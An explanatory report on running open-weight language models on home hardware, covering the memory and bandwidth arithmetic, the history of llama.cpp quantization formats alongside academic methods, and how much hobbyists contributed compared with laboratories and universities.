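# How much hobbyists and open-source developers speed up AI inference and the spread of AI capabilities

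## What does it take to run a language model at home, and who are the hobbyists?

Inference is the use of a trained AI model to produce output. Most people do it on a company's servers, through a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. Local inference means running a model on one's own machine. It requires an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Anyone with the weights can run the model, and the developer can neither see what they do with it nor switch it off. Volunteers and enthusiasts write much of the software that makes this practical on ordinary computers. How much of the progress comes from them, rather than from AI companies, universities and chip makers, matters for how cheap AI gets and how quickly dangerous abilities, especially hacking, reach people whom no company supervises.

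On July 27, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used in data centres, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. vLLM, an open-source program that companies use to serve models to many users at once, supported K3 from the first day, but the smallest set-ups in vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) use eight of NVIDIA's B300 cards or sixteen of the older B200s. SGLang, a rival program, also supported K3 that day, after joint work with Moonshot and NVIDIA described in LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026).

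People with their own machines had to wait briefly to run K3. Most of them use llama.cpp, an open-source program that dates from March 2023, and it did not yet support the operations in K3's new design. One early set of converted files, *Kimi K3 GGUF* (GGUF is the file format llama.cpp uses), came with the warning "Nothing here runs yet." By July 28, a developer known as pwilkin had written the missing code, and GrEarl had rebuilt an 865 GiB copy of the model to match it, in a separate upload also titled *Kimi K3 GGUF*. GrEarl has no machine that can run it, but another user ran it on a cloud server with eight B200 GPUs and got about 17.5 tokens, or word-pieces, a second.

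Smaller machines could also run K3, but only barely. Daily News' *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp*, a short item on a news-summary site and so a weak source, describes K3 running at 0.23 tokens a second on a workstation with 512 GB of ordinary memory and two RTX 6000 graphics cards. gavamedia's *deltafin* runs K3 on a single Mac by downloading parts of the model as calculations need them and keeping them on disk.

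Moonshot trained K3 and gave it away, and within days or weeks other people had it running on hardware far below what the company recommended. This was possible partly for technical reasons, since a home computer has particular limits and each contributor works on one of them.

### What has to fit in memory

A language model works on tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word, and it generates text one token at a time. For each token, the processor multiplies numbers that represent the text by the model's weights, layer after layer, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

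In each layer the model also relates the newest token to all the earlier ones. For every token it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key determines how much that token matters to the newest one, and the value holds what it contributes. Neither changes afterwards, so the program stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them at each step. In a standard model this cache grows with every token, while the weights stay the same size.

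The memory a model needs is therefore a sum:

memory = weights + KV cache + overhead

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, used this sum to work out the largest model that fits on a gaming graphics card. It allowed 0.54 bytes for each weight, which is typical once someone has compressed the weights to about four bits apiece. It allowed 6.6 GiB for the cache of a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB for overhead such as the graphics software's own needs. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.) For a model with 27 billion weights:

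27 billion × 0.54 bytes = 14.6 GB = 13.6 GiB

13.6 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 22.2 GiB

Epoch AI counts a card sold as 24 GB, such as the RTX 4090, as having 22.37 GiB of memory, so it can hold at most about 27 billion weights. A 32 GB card, such as the RTX 5090, has 29.8 GiB. Subtracting the cache and overhead leaves 21.2 GiB, enough for 42 billion weights on these figures, though Epoch AI puts the limit at about 40 billion.

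The ceiling depends heavily on the assumptions. Models that reason at length before they answer can write 20,000 tokens at a time, and Epoch AI puts the cache for that at 15 GiB. By the same calculation, a 24 GB card has room for only about 11 billion weights. However, Epoch AI's conversion from GB to GiB looks too strict, because graphics memory comes in binary units. The listing in RigBase's *2x RTX 3090* (2026) shows 24,576 MiB on each 24 GB card, which is a full 24 GiB. That correction alone would raise the ceiling to about 30 billion weights.

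Newer models also need much less cache. Most of K3's layers, for example, keep a fixed-size state instead of a growing cache. Alibaba's Qwen 4 35B-A3B, released on December 3, 2026, has 35 billion weights, going by its name, plus a large lookup table. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* reports running it a day later on an RTX 3090, a 24 GB gaming card from 2020. The reviewer left the 11.5 GB table in ordinary memory and put the rest on the card, where it took up 22.3 GiB. That left no room for anything like a 6.6 GiB cache, but the model still generated about 127 tokens a second. Epoch AI's numbers are best read as a cautious estimate for the standard designs of 2025.

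Even with adjustments of this kind, K3 is far too large for a gaming card. The weights Moonshot published take up 1.56 TB, about 65 times the memory of an RTX 3090. The smallest version from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, is 594 GB, and Unsloth's *Kimi K3* recommends at least 610 GB of total memory to run it.

### Why memory also sets the speed

Once a model fits, the usual limit on its speed is how quickly the machine can move weights from memory to the processor. The processor has only a tiny store of its own (6 MB of shared cache on an RTX 3090), so it has to fetch the weights again for every token it generates. In a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights every time, that is the entire file. This gives an upper bound:

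tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Generating each token with the 27-billion-weight model requires reading 14.6 GB from memory. The RTX 3090 moves 936 GB a second, according to the start-up log in Ollman's *From 25 to 283 tok/s*, so it can generate at most 64 tokens a second. In *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, Bartlett (2026) measured about 44 tokens a second for a model of that size on the same card. Some shortfall is normal because memory rarely reaches its rated speed and the processor also has to read the cache. Bartlett's copy of the model may have been larger than 0.54 bytes per weight, too.

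Ordinary memory (RAM) is much slower. A desktop computer typically has two memory channels, each 8 bytes wide. With DDR5-5600 modules, a common type, that makes

2 × 8 bytes × 5.6 billion transfers a second = 89.6 GB a second

and the same model can run at no more than 6 tokens a second. That is four or five words a second, about as fast as most people read. On older DDR4-2133 modules the bound drops to 2.3 tokens.

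Bartlett's other measurement is good evidence that arithmetic is not the bottleneck. The same card, running the same model, processed a 4,100-token prompt at 1,540 tokens a second, 35 times faster than it wrote. A prompt's tokens are all available at the start, so the program can process many of them each time it loads a set of weights. When the model is writing, each token depends on the one before, so the program has to load the weights again for every token. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026), a study of who develops llama.cpp, gives this as the reason the project could start out on ordinary processors. If moving weights is the slow part, most of a graphics card's capacity for arithmetic goes unused, and RAM that people already own becomes a workable substitute.

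Given this bound, a model runs faster if each weight is stored in fewer bytes or if fewer weights are read per token. A mixture-of-experts model reads fewer weights because most of them are divided into many separate blocks, called experts, and only a few experts are used for each token. The "A3B" in Qwen's model names means that about 3 billion of the 35 billion weights are active at a time, or about 1.6 GB per token. Two channels of DDR4-2133 could deliver that 21 times a second. Bartlett (2026), in *Nineteen gigabytes of my 3090 sat empty. The 3060 kept up*, got 20 tokens a second from an earlier Qwen model of this shape on a GTX 1650, a card with just 4 GB, while 38 of the model's 40 expert layers sat in DDR4-2133 memory. The estimate ignores the work done by the card, so the close match is partly luck, but the size of the effect is right. Keeping part of a model in ordinary memory like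 this is called offloading, and it also helps with much larger models. Unsloth's *Kimi K2* gives a speed of about 5 tokens a second for an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion weights, on one 24 GB card and 256 GB of RAM.

K3 activates 104 billion weights per token, so even a machine that can hold the model in memory has a lot of data to read. A machine without enough memory must fetch weights from disk, which is at least ten times slower. At the workstation's 0.23 tokens a second, a 300-word answer takes about half an hour, and longer in practice because K3 always reasons before it answers.

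A machine with enough memory and bandwidth still needs software that supports the model, because the weights are only numbers that a program has to apply in the right order. GrEarl's first upload of K3 could not have loaded even with the new code, because many of the names inside the file were too long for llama.cpp and the vocabulary was missing. K3 also came without the usual template for laying out a conversation, because Moonshot had written that step as code. GrEarl adapted a template by a developer known as Xenova and checked it against Moonshot's code in 28 test cases.

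### Who does the work

One working K3 file thus depends on a model company, a llama.cpp developer, a template writer, a converter and a tester with access to a very expensive server. Not all of them are hobbyists, meaning people who contribute although it is not their job. GrEarl seems to be one, though nothing on the upload confirms it. The final conversion took 38.5 minutes of graphics-card time and cost less than eight dollars, which almost anyone could afford. The motive can be simple curiosity. AtomicBot's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, another set of files, has a note explaining that most people will not be able to run them, and that they are for the few who can and as an archive for when hardware or software catches up.

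Academics mostly contribute methods, but sometimes whole programs, such as vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley. Chip makers such as NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Huawei pay engineers to make open software run well on their products. Their work is a large part of why llama.cpp's site can list support for everything from laptop processors to the B200. Model companies train the models and sometimes publish fast code with them, as Moonshot did for K3, but Lee and colleagues found that they rarely maintain the code that runs their models in llama.cpp.

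Start-ups that began as hobby projects are the hardest to classify, because the people in them do the same work as before but are no longer hobbyists. Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in March 2023, founded a company around it that June, and has been an employee of Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, since February 2026. A count of hobbyist work would include the code he wrote in spring 2023 but not the code he wrote this spring.

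Any figure for the hobbyists' share therefore depends on how contributors are classified. Lee and colleagues classified the author of each of 7,681 accepted changes to llama.cpp, first by membership of the project's organisation on GitHub, the code-sharing site, then by e-mail domain, then by the employer on their profile. If none of these gave an answer, they recorded the affiliation as unknown. The rule is sensible, but it can misclassify people in both directions. An engineer who names no employer may be counted as a volunteer, and a volunteer who joins the core team is no longer counted as one. Some people are hard to classify under any rule. The most active individual contributor to llama.cpp's code for NVIDIA cards is a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who, according to Lee and colleagues, contributes in a private capacity. The definition used here makes the researcher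 a hobbyist, though a university pays their salary and presumably helped them develop their skills.

### What a "share of the progress" can mean

Even with everyone in the right category, "how much of the progress is due to hobbyists?" can mean three things: who had the idea, who made it work on machines that people commonly own, or what would be missing or would have come later if hobbyists had done nothing.

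An independent contributor can help adapt a method without having helped invent it, as happened with Kimi Delta Attention, K3's new method for relating tokens to one another. Moonshot invented it and released a kernel for it, a small routine tuned to one kind of chip that does the heavy arithmetic. The vLLM team extended the kernel to more kinds of graphics card. Shikhar Mishra, an independent contributor, then sped it up for NVIDIA's H100, and within a day the vLLM team had tested that version on newer chips and built it into their program. Mishra clearly contributed to the adaptation, though only for data-centre chips. It is harder to judge how much difference this made. vLLM's engineers were already working on the same kernel and might have found the same improvements in a week, or might never have looked, since they were focused on newer hardware.

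People outside Moonshot did most of the work of adapting K3 to home machines. Unsloth took pwilkin's code, fixed bugs and added support for images, and AtomicBot added K3 support to its own variant of llama.cpp. If pwilkin had not written the code that week, one of these companies would probably have written it, perhaps days later and perhaps less well. Losing all volunteers for three years would be a much bigger change than losing one, because it would also remove the llama.cpp that both companies built on.

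The following sections separate what hobbyists invented, what they adapted and how much difference they made, because each question needs different evidence. Papers and their dates settle most questions of invention, and public records of code changes settle most questions of adaptation. There is no such record of how much difference hobbyists made, though that question matters most for how fast dangerous abilities spread.

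## How does quantization shrink a model, and who worked it out?

Laboratories have usually published model weights as 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes each. Quantization replaces these with shorter numbers. Meta released its first LLaMA models in February 2023. *Inference performance evaluation for LLMs on edge devices* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) lists the version with 7 billion weights at 13 GB in its original form and 3.9 GB at 4 bits, and the largest version, with 65 billion, at 120 GB and 38.5 GB. A smaller model needs less memory and tends to run faster, since moving the weights is the usual bottleneck. But quantization makes almost every weight slightly wrong, and methods differ mainly in which of these errors they allow.

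### Rounding in blocks

Q4_0, llama.cpp's original 4-bit format, uses the simplest procedure. The conversion program cuts each table of weights into blocks of 32. In each block, it divides the weight furthest from zero by −8 to get the block's scale. It then divides every weight in the block by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores the result. The stored numbers run from −8 to 7, so each fits in 4 bits. When the model runs, llama.cpp multiplies each stored number by the scale to get an approximate weight back.

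Suppose the weight furthest from zero in a block is −0.40. The scale is then 0.05, and six of the 32 weights might come out like this:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.05 | Stored number | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 6.2 | 6 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| −0.18 | −3.6 | −4 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.15 | +0.02 |
| 0.07 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
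| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |

The scale itself is a 16-bit number, so a block takes

32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 144 ÷ 32 = 4.5 bits per weight

*Module quant_std*, the documentation of an independent library that reads these files, gives the same layout as 18 bytes per block.

The blocks limit the error that one large weight can cause. If the largest weight in the example were −1.60, the scale would be 0.20, the weights 0.07 and 0.02 would both become zero, and 0.13 would become 0.20. The other 31 weights in the block would lose precision, whereas with a single scale for a whole table, one extreme weight would reduce the precision of millions. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the general rule that if the errors spread evenly over a step of size Δ, their variance is Δ²/12. One more bit per weight halves the step and so cuts the variance to about a quarter. Halving the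 largest weight in the block has the same effect, which is why smaller blocks can improve accuracy without extra bits for the weights.

A variant called Q4_1 also stores an offset for each block, which helps when its weights are mostly positive or mostly negative. The offset takes another 16 bits, which brings the total to 5 bits per weight.

### Blocks within blocks

Smaller blocks need more scales, and the scales take up space. On April 29, 2023, seven weeks after Georgi Gerganov created the llama.cpp repository, a contributor suggested a way around this. ikawrakow (2023), in *QX_4 quantization*, a post on the project's GitHub page, noted that blocks of 16 weights gave better results than blocks of 32, and asked what blocks of 8 would do. (ikawrakow is the user name of Iwan Kawrakow.) With a 16-bit scale for every 8 weights, a 4-bit format would really need

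(8 × 4 + 16) ÷ 8 = 6 bits per weight

ikawrakow's solution was to quantize the scales as well. Sixteen blocks of 8 weights form a "super-block" of 128. Each small block gets an 8-bit scale, and a single 16-bit number for the super-block converts those to their true size:

(128 × 4 + 16 × 8 + 16) ÷ 128 = 5.125 bits per weight

ikawrakow tested this on LLaMA by measuring perplexity, which tracks how badly a model predicts a sample text. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. The 7-billion-weight model scored 6.14 at 4 bits, 6.36 at 3 bits and 8.36 at 2 bits. An earlier 2-bit attempt had scored 10.63, so the gain at 2 bits was large, but at 4 bits ikawrakow found only a small improvement. Two bits were still a bad bargain. The 13-billion-weight model at 2 bits took 4.95 GB and scored 6.74, worse than the smaller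 model at 4 bits in 4.2 GB.

The formats that llama.cpp adopted in June 2023, the K-quants, kept the super-blocks but changed most of the numbers. According to the table of formats in Hugging Face's *GGUF*, the 4-bit version has eight blocks of 32 weights, and each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset. Two 16-bit numbers, one for the scales and one for the offsets, serve the whole super-block:

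(256 × 4 + 8 × 12 + 2 × 16) ÷ 256 = 4.5 bits per weight

That is exactly the size of Q4_0, and every block now has an offset too.

A format also needs kernels for each kind of chip. The llama.cpp commit that added the K-quants, *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*, includes kernels for Intel and AMD processors, Apple's chips and NVIDIA cards. According to its notes, the 3-bit kernel for NVIDIA cards began about 50% slower than Q4_0 and was within 10% of it after several rewrites. ikawrakow found a bug in the 2-bit kernel only when larger models began producing nonsense, because the smallest model's answers had looked fine.

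Most people use K-quants in mixes, which store some of a model's tables at higher precision than others, so the files are larger than the format's name implies. llama.cpp's *quantize*, the guide to the conversion tool, lists Q4_K_S (small) at 4.58 bits per weight and Q4_K_M (medium) at 4.84 for a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. The file sizes Kurt reports for a Llama 3.1 model work out to 4.67 and 4.89. Epoch AI assumed 0.54 bytes, or 4.32 bits, per weight when it estimated the largest model that fits on a gaming card. At Q4_K_M's 4.89 bits, the weights of its 27-billion-weight model would take 16.5 GB instead of 14.6 GB.

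Nobody has published a full account of why the K-quants look as they do. The post by ikawrakow explains the super-block, but it doesn't explain the adopted layout, such as why the 4-bit format went back to blocks of 32 or why the 3-bit and 6-bit formats have no offsets. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at UC Santa Cruz that wrote the code for running llama.cpp inside a web browser, reports that the design decisions "were never explicitly laid out", which is slightly too strong given that post. Written descriptions also contradict one another. *Llamas on the Web* describes all K-quants as having blocks of 32 and no offsets, which doesn't match Hugging Face's table. A comment in a copy of the source code, *k quants*, puts the 2-bit format at 2.5625 bits per weight, but the fields listed beneath it add up to 2.625.

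### What the academic methods minimise

While volunteers were adjusting block sizes, university researchers were working on the errors themselves. In each layer a model multiplies a row of weights by a list of inputs, numbers that stand for the text so far, and adds up the products:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

If rounding changes each weight by an error e, the output changes by e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + e₃x₃ + …, where each x is the input that weight multiplies. A small error on a large input can therefore matter more than a large error on an input that is always close to zero. *GuidedQuant* (Kim, El Halabi and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main approaches to quantizing a finished model. One minimises the squared error in each layer's output. The other considers each weight separately and counts its error more heavily the more that weight affects the model's final predictions.

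LLM.int8, published in August 2022 by Tim Dettmers of the University of Washington with colleagues at Meta and Hugging Face, rounds weights and inputs to 8 bits, but keeps the few extremely large inputs, and the weights they are multiplied by, in 16 bits. It doesn't explicitly minimise anything. llama.cpp, which took little from LLM.int8, uses formats that compress only the weights, though some of its kernels temporarily round the inputs to 8 bits as well.

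Researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) and ETH Zurich published GPTQ in October 2022. The method minimises the error in each layer's output on a sample of text. It rounds a layer's weights one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to cancel as much of the new error as possible. The adjustment depends on how the inputs vary together, because one weight can make up for another only if their inputs tend to be large at the same time. Chen and colleagues point out that GPTQ models ran on a graphics card, while llama.cpp could run on an ordinary processor.

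QLoRA, from the University of Washington in May 2023, is a method for further training a model that is already compressed. It freezes the 4-bit weights and trains a small set of extra weights on top. The sixteen values a 4-bit weight can take are closer together near zero, where most weights are, so that each value is used about equally often. QLoRA also quantizes its scales, which the paper calls double quantization. Storing one 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, and 8-bit scales reduce that to about 0.13 bits.

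Levine and colleagues point out how similar this is to the K-quants. llama.cpp could not have copied it from the QLoRA paper, because ikawrakow's post is more than three weeks older. The two groups almost certainly had the same idea independently. Levine and colleagues also note that engineers in signal processing had already been compressing such constants for a long time.

AWQ, from MIT in June 2023, is based on the finding that a small share of a model's weights matters far more than the rest because those weights are multiplied by large inputs. It scales these weights up by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. This keeps the product the same but makes the rounding error smaller relative to the weights. AWQ tries a range of factors and keeps those that give the smallest output error. People who use llama.cpp can apply the method before they convert a model,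 and Qwen, Alibaba's model team, explains how in its documentation.

### The importance matrix

llama.cpp's own version of this idea is the importance matrix, which ikawrakow added in early 2024. Its purpose follows from squaring the output error and averaging it over a sample of text:

average of (e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + …)² = the sum of eⱼ² × average(xⱼ²), plus terms that multiply different errors together

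GPTQ uses the whole expression, while the importance matrix drops the terms that link one weight's error to another's. This leaves one number per input, the average of its square, which takes much less memory and computation. According to llama.cpp's documentation, a tool runs the model over a sample text and records the squared inputs, and the conversion program then uses those values when it rounds the weights.

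In the example block, suppose the sample text shows that the weight 0.13 usually meets an input of about 10 and the other five meet inputs of about 0.1. With the scale of 0.05, the program recovers 0.13 as 0.15, so the output is off by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. With a scale of 0.0433, the program recovers 0.13 exactly from the stored number 3. The largest weight, −0.40, no longer fits because it would need a stored number of −9.2, so it becomes −0.35. But the inputs to the other five weights are so small that their errors together change the output by only about 0.01. The second scale therefore makes the layer's output far more accurate, even though it makes the largest weight much less accurate.

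Even bartowski, who publishes many quantized models on Hugging Face, admitted in a post to having wrongly told people that the importance matrix decides how many bits each weight gets. The matrix only affects the choice of scale. The program tries a range of scales for each block and keeps the one that restores the important weights best. EAddario (2025) later proposed a tool for llama.cpp that does decide how many bits to use. It measures the error of each table in every format, then finds the best mix of formats for a given file size.

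The importance matrix helps most at low precision. In figures that llama.cpp's developers published for a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model, the smallest 3-bit format's perplexity (lower is better) fell from 3.78 to 3.66 at almost the same size, 27.9 GiB. A new 2-bit format took 23.7 GiB and scored 4.00, while the mostly 3-bit format it replaced took 27.1 GiB and scored 3.82.

At 4 bits, the academic methods and the importance matrix perform similarly in measurements from the documentation of vLLM's compression tool. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights had a perplexity of 6.24 unquantized, 6.96 with plain rounding to 4 bits, 6.92 with GPTQ, 6.89 with AWQ, 6.85 with the importance matrix and 6.83 with GPTQ and the importance matrix combined. Gaps this small on one model don't show much about which method is best. It is more interesting that a program for data centres now offers the importance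 matrix, a method from llama.cpp.

ikawrakow took more directly from the academics for the formats below 3 bits, the I-quants. According to Levine and colleagues, their inspiration was a family of methods that includes QuIP#, from Cornell University. An I-quant doesn't store each weight separately. It stores a group, usually of eight, as the number of an entry in a codebook of common patterns. With 256 patterns, the sizes of eight weights fit into 8 bits and their signs into at most 8 more, so each weight takes 2 bits or less before scales. Rival methods get better results by adjusting the codebook and parts of the model in many hours of computation on an expensive graphics card. In a discussion on Hugging Face, *What 2bit quantization approach are you using?*, ikawrakow explained the decision not to do this. llama.cpp is for people with ordinary machines, and they have to be able to quantize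 their own models in a reasonable time.

### How much accuracy is lost?

For years, people choosing a llama.cpp format relied mostly on anecdotes and perplexity scores for different models. Kurt's evaluation, from January 2026, compares 13 formats on one model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Kurt made every file from the same 16-bit original with the same version of llama.cpp's conversion tool, changing only the format, and ran five tests on each: GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), IFEval (following instructions), MMLU (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods). The table gives a selection, with bits per weight calculated from the file sizes.

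| Format | Bits per weight | Size (GiB) | Conversion time (s) | GSM8K (%) | Average of five tests (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (16-bit) | 16 | 14.96 | – | 77.6 | 69.5 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 | 29 | 77.5 | 69.4 | 7.33 |
| Q5_0 | 5.57 | 5.21 | 28 | 79.1 | 69.9 | 7.43 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 | 42 | 77.4 | 69.2 | 7.56 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.67 | 4.36 | 43 | 77.3 | 69.2 | 7.62 |
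| Q4_0 | 4.64 | 4.33 | 27 | 75.7 | 68.0 | 7.74 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.00 | 3.74 | 32 | 73.2 | 68.1 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 3.41 | 27 | 68.3 | 65.5 | 8.96 |

The model loses almost no quality down to about 4.7 bits per weight, where the file is 71% smaller. Below that, the losses grow quickly, especially in mathematics, where one wrong step ruins the answer. Q5_0 scores higher than the original on GSM8K, but this is almost certainly noise, because the standard error is more than a point. The nine-point drop for Q3_K_S is far too large to be noise. Perplexity is the steadier measure here, and it rises with each cut in size.

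Q4_K_S and Q4_0 are nearly the same size, so comparing them is a fair test of the K-quant design. Q4_K_S scores 1.7 points higher on GSM8K and 1.2 points higher on the average, and its perplexity is lower. This modest gain is in line with what ikawrakow saw at 4 bits in 2023.

Kurt gave the conversion tool no importance matrix, so the files people download are often somewhat better than these. For Llama-3.1-8B, ikawrakow measured a perplexity 2.9% above the original for Q4_K_S, against 4.1% in Kurt's figures. With a newer 4.5-bit format in a separate version of llama.cpp, ikawrakow reduced the increase to 1.77%. In *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K*, ikawrakow explains that the reason for the format was that rounding degrades Llama 3 models much more than earlier ones. A result for one 8-billion-weight model from 2024 may therefore not apply to the much larger models of 2026.

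Quantization also changes how a model formats its answers. For the GSM8K scores in the table, a correct number anywhere in the answer counts. Under a stricter rule that also requires the expected layout, the original model scored 24.6%, Q4_K_M 14.5%, Q3_K_M 9.9% and Q5_0 37.7%. A program that parses the model's output could run into problems with these changes long before a person noticed them.

Converting the model took 27 to 43 seconds on a server with 96 processor cores. A home computer would take longer, but probably minutes rather than days. The server's speed results were strange. The 16-bit model ran at 2.83 tokens a second, so it read about 45 GB of weights a second, only half of what an ordinary desktop's memory can deliver in theory. Q8_0 ran faster than Q4_0 despite being nearly twice the size. Something other than memory was slowing the server, perhaps the traffic between its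 two processors. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from tests on two Macs and a gaming card. Across three pairs of 4-bit and 8-bit files, the 4-bit file ran 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as the 8-bit one, a smaller gain than the difference in size would suggest.

### What the laboratories do now

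The methods described so far start from a finished model. A laboratory can also train the model to tolerate rounding, which is called quantization-aware training. At each step the training program rounds the weights as the target format would, measures the rounded model's error, and uses that error to correct a full-precision copy of the weights. Over many steps the model settles on weights that still work after rounding. This takes training data and a lot of computing power, so laboratories have a clear advantage over outsiders.

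Google uses quantization-aware training (QAT) for its Gemma 4 models, as it did for Gemma 3 in April 2025, and publishes the results in llama.cpp's own file format. Qiu and colleagues list one of these releases, "gemma-4-12B-it-qat-q4_0-gguf", among their sources. It uses Q4_0, which Hugging Face's table marks as a legacy format that few people still use. Google presumably chose Q4_0 because many programs run it fast and because a model trained for a simple format has less need for a more sophisticated one.

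OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 with most weights already at 4 bits, in a format called MXFP4. The format comes from a standard that chip makers and large technology companies agreed on in 2023, and newer chips can calculate with it directly. Like Q4_0, it stores numbers in blocks of 32 that share a scale, but the scale has only 8 bits, so the total is 4.25 bits per weight. Qiu and colleagues tested a 63.4 GB file of gpt-oss-120b, which ran on a Mac with 128 GB of memory but failed on one with 64 GB.

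Moonshot also released Kimi K3 already compressed, with 1.56 TB of weights at about 4.5 bits each. People outside the company still shrank it further. GrEarl's 865 GiB copy averages about 2.7 bits per weight, and Unsloth's smallest version about 1.7. When a lab releases a model at 4 bits, others can no longer get the easy fourfold reduction, and shrinking it further takes it into the range where Kurt's smaller model began to get worse at arithmetic.

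### Who was first?

| Date | Step | Who | New or adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Separate scales for small groups of a language model's weights (ZeroQuant) | Laboratory (Microsoft) | New for language models |
| August 2022 | Large inputs kept in 16 bits, the rest in 8 (LLM.int8) | Academics, with Meta and Hugging Face | New |
| October 2022 | Rounding that corrects its own errors (GPTQ) | Academics | New for models of this size |
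| March 2023 | 4-bit blocks on ordinary processors (llama.cpp) | Hobbyist (Gerganov) | Adapted |
| April to June 2023 | Blocks within blocks (K-quants) | Probably hobbyist (ikawrakow) | New for language models |
| May 2023 | Double quantization (QLoRA) | Academics | Same idea, independently |
| June 2023 | Enlarging important weights before rounding (AWQ) | Academics | New |
| Early 2024 | Importance matrix and I-quants | Probably hobbyist (ikawrakow) | Adapted |
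| April 2025 | Models trained for llama.cpp's Q4_0 (Gemma 3) | Laboratory (Google) | Adapted |
| August 2025 | A large open model released in a chip makers' 4-bit format (gpt-oss) | Laboratory (OpenAI) | Adapted |

I say "probably" because I know of no record of whether anyone paid ikawrakow for this work. The commit that added the K-quants has a personal Gmail address, which is weak evidence that nobody did.

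Only one of the hobbyists' steps was a new idea, the nested blocks of the K-quants, and academics were less than a month behind them. The theory of quantization would look much the same today without the hobbyists. But they worked under constraints that the academics mostly did not. The format had to run on an ordinary processor, and anyone had to be able to convert a model at home without much computing power. Many people evidently wanted such a format. In May 2026, Levine and colleagues counted 177,691 models on Hugging Face that their llama.cpp code could run, compared with 41,632 and 400 for two rival programs that run models in a browser.

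The hobbyists' share of this work also came mostly from very few people. Gerganov wrote the original program, and ikawrakow did most of the work on the K-quants, the importance matrix and the I-quants.

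## Who devised the other ways of running large models on small machines?

Quantization makes each weight smaller. The other useful techniques speed up the arithmetic, shrink the KV cache, read fewer weights for each token or keep some of the weights in cheaper memory. Most of them came from universities and large laboratories. The clearest exception is a way of extending a model's context, which someone posted on Reddit in June 2023.

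### Kernels

Vector instructions apply one operation to many numbers at once. AVX2, a set of these instructions found in most desktop processors of the past decade, works on 32 bytes at a time. A Q4_0 block has 32 weights, so once a kernel unpacks them to one byte each, they exactly fill one AVX2 register. A few instructions then multiply each weight by its input and add up the products.

The order of the weights in memory also affects speed. Processors fetch memory in 64-byte chunks, and a kernel runs fast when the numbers it needs next are in the chunk it has just fetched. *KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Tsinghua University for running very large models on one machine. Intel's newer server chips have instructions called AMX that multiply small tiles of numbers in one go. PyTorch, the standard AI library, used them through Intel's own code and reached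 5.4 trillion operations a second out of a possible 73.7 trillion, or 7%. The Tsinghua group attributed this mainly to the memory layout. Their own kernel stores the weights in tile-shaped blocks, and it ran 1.7 to 4.3 times as fast as existing ones in small tests.

Hand-tuning of this kind is much older than language models. Kazushige Goto, its best-known practitioner, started writing matrix kernels for fun while working at Japan's patent office. By the mid-2000s he was at the University of Texas and had written some of the fastest in the world.

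It is hard to say how much llama.cpp's kernels speed up inference, because few people run the same file through an optimized program and a plain one. *MemVanta* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that comparison. On the same processor, with the same 4-bit model, llama.cpp processed a prompt at 45.8 tokens a second and generated text at 7.8, while the paper's new program managed 3.2 and 1.5. But the new program deliberately gives up speed to save memory, and it used about half as much, so the kernels explain only part of the fivefold gap in generation.

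University researchers also write kernels for llama.cpp. Levine and colleagues contributed their browser kernels through more than 100 code changes. The kernels generated tokens 45% to 69% faster than the two rival browser programs but processed prompts more slowly.

New chips don't automatically get kernels that make full use of them. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (2026) finds that the newest graphics card is often the least well used, because its attention kernel doesn't turn the better hardware into faster generation.

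### Attention and its cache

For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, each attention head (one of several parallel copies of the step that relates tokens to one another) calculates 64 million scores, one for every pair of tokens. At two bytes each, the scores take up 128 MB. A straightforward program writes them to the graphics card's main memory, reads them back to turn them into proportions, and writes the proportions back to memory.

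FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published in May 2022, avoids this. It works on small tiles of the table that fit in the chip's fast on-board memory and keeps running totals, so it can calculate the proportions without storing the whole table. The answer is the same apart from rounding. The method helps mostly with long prompts, and a home user will hardly notice the gain while waiting for the next token of a short chat.

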